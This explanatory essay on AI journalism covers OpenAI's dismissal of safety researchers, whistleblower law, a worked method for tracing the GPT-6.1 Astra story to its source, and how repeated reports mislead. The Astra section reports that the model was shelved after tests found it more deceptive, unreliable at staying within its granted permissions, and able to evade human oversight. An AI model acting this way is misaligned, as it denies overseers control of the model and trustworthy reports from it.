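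Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, of being the leaker. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help investigate the break-in, and Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, talked to him on Slack and Signal. Korbak maintains that these messages were ordinary work with an evaluator, which could be true even if they broke a rule about approved apps. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

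Nobody has established publicly who the leaker was, whether any of the three passed on a secret, or whether their safety advocacy influenced the decision. OpenAI hasn't published its findings, and the three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The disappearing messages may have contained evidence for either side.

Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning before they joined OpenAI, so their concern predates the loss of their jobs. But the company had also tolerated a lot of criticism. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Their agreement is only modest support for their account, because they wrote their letter together.

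The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to let its researchers talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed, but as thezvi points out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement is almost no evidence of its intentions. Its later actions are more informative. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. In November, OpenAI included METR among the four evaluators it announced, though with a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

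CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this. His account is second-hand, but if he is right, OpenAI's staff will say less publicly in future, even if the company's problems get worse.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Whether the law protects employees depends on their job, what they disclose and whom they tell. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, these employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

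If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates.

These provisions may not cover an engineer on another team, and they do not cover anyone who goes to a journalist or an evaluator such as METR. If Korbak told his managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor dangerous models, SB 53 might protect him, but it would not protect him for telling Greenblatt the same thing over Signal.

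Other laws fill some of the gaps:

- California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report suspected violations of law to the government or a manager.
- The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation.
- The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, which became relevant to Anthropic when it listed its shares.
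- In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can even protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent.

The 2024 letter asked for a general right to tell the public about a danger even when no law has been broken. None of these laws gives American employees that right.

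Company rules therefore matter a lot. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including its models' architectures (their basic designs). OpenAI's leak investigation also concerned model architectures, so Anthropic's rule would not have permitted that disclosure either.

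### How to trace a story to its origin

Readers can trace a news story to the earliest report by following phrases such as "the Journal reported". They can then find the source for each claim and note whether the article names that source. "People familiar with the matter" may have excellent access, but readers can't judge their motives or tell whether two newspapers spoke to the same person. The last step is to look for a document or a statement on the record.

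OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a good case to practise on. Zeff (2026) first reported it in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, which the Wall Street Journal published at 6 pm Eastern time on 28 September. Mint's syndicated copy, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, includes more of the text. The report's main source is named and has a relevant job. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Journal an interview.

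Reuters' first story, published by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, repeated the Journal's report and added that OpenAI had not immediately answered Reuters' questions. At that point, Reuters had confirmed only that the Journal had published the story. A later Reuters version, published by The Business Times as *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, says OpenAI had confirmed the decision and quotes Jain. It still credits the Journal for the finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

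Other outlets made the origin harder to see:

- Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* says that CNBC had "confirmed" the decision, but the evidence it quotes is another statement from Jain.
- The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* credits "other reports" with details that were already in the Journal's article.
- The summary of an Engadget story by Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credits *The New York Times*. A reader would have to find the *Times* article to know whether its reporters had a source other than OpenAI.

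News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also called Jain's interview with the Journal an "internal interview", which sounds like a leaked document. It reported that the model "engaged in" scope authorization, as if that were a kind of misbehaviour. The Journal's own wording was loose on the second point. Jain stated more clearly that the model did not reliably stay within the scope and permissions it had been given.

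| Claim | Best available source | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's confirmation on 28 September | Almost certain, because the decision was OpenAI's |
| OpenAI had planned an October release | The Journal, without a named source for this detail | Probable |
| The model was more deceptive than its predecessor | Jain's account of internal tests | Plausible, but outsiders have no scores to check |
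| Safety was the only reason for the decision | Jain's explanation | Impossible to check from outside |

The last two claims need more caution than the headlines suggested. Cancelling a product costs money, so OpenAI had a reason not to exaggerate the problem. But it had just endorsed slower development, and cancelling a product on safety grounds helped show it was serious. The word "shelved" also leaves unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model.

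### Why repetition misleads

Goldman's point about experts who repeat each other applies equally to newspapers. Suppose a reader gives a rumour odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of being true. A newspaper that checks such rumours is four times as likely to report one if it is true. If three newspapers check it independently and all report it, the odds become:

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 16 to 1

That is a probability of about 94%. If two of the newspapers only repeat the first, the reader should count the evidence once:

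1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds

The probability is then 50%, however many more outlets carry the story.

Most coverage falls between these extremes. Suppose a newspaper that checks for itself publishes 80% of true rumours and 20% of false ones. Now suppose that the second and third newspapers each have a 50% chance of copying the first without checking. If the rumour is true, each publishes it with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each extra report therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5:

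1/4 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

This corresponds to about 69%. Other rates of copying give these results:

| How often the second and third newspapers copy | Probability after three reports |
|---|---|
| Never | 94% |
| 10% of the time | 90% |
| 50% of the time | 69% |
| 90% of the time | 53% |
| Always | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative, and a story sourced to a named executive deserves a much higher ratio than 4. Dependence can also vary between claims in the same story. When Reuters got OpenAI's confirmation, readers no longer had to worry that the Journal had misunderstood the decision. They still had only OpenAI's word for how the model had behaved in tests, and ten more outlets quoting Jain would not have changed that.

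### Who pays for AI journalism, and what access costs

Many news organisations do business with the companies they cover. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. The *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The Associated Press and *The Atlantic* also have licensing agreements with OpenAI, while *The New York Times* is suing it over copyright. A reader could suspect the organisations with licensing deals of going easy on OpenAI and the *Times* of being too harsh.

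Those suspicions don't settle whether a particular article is accurate. The Journal broke the news of the cancelled model, and ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that it also broke the news of the dismissals. *The Atlantic* published Robinson's criticism. But these examples don't prove that money has no influence, because readers can't see which stories editors decided not to pursue.

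Donors pay for some coverage as well. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, funds reporters in established newsrooms. Its backers have included Open Philanthropy, which also pays for AI safety research. Even if a donor never sees a draft, its money can increase the number of stories on the subjects it cares about.

The usual safeguards against financial influence on news coverage are to keep advertising and licensing staff out of editorial decisions, give donors no say over articles, and disclose financial ties where readers will see them. The Associated Press uses unnamed sources only with a manager's approval and only if they are in a position to know the facts. It uses them for information, not opinion.

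Companies can also offer access instead of money. Under an embargo, a company shows reporters a document early if they promise not to publish before an agreed time. For example, OpenAI sent journalists a draft of its Astra results before the launch. An embargo gives reporters time to read a long system card and call a specialist, which improves the first stories. But a dozen articles may then appear at once, all based on one document, and a reporter who wants early access again may hesitate to annoy the company.

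Some embargoes forbid reporters to seek outside comment. Charles Seife reported in *Scientific American* in 2016 that the US Food and Drug Administration had briefed selected reporters in 2014 on its plans to regulate e-cigarettes, on condition that they not contact outside experts before the announcement. Outlets can refuse such terms or tell readers about them.
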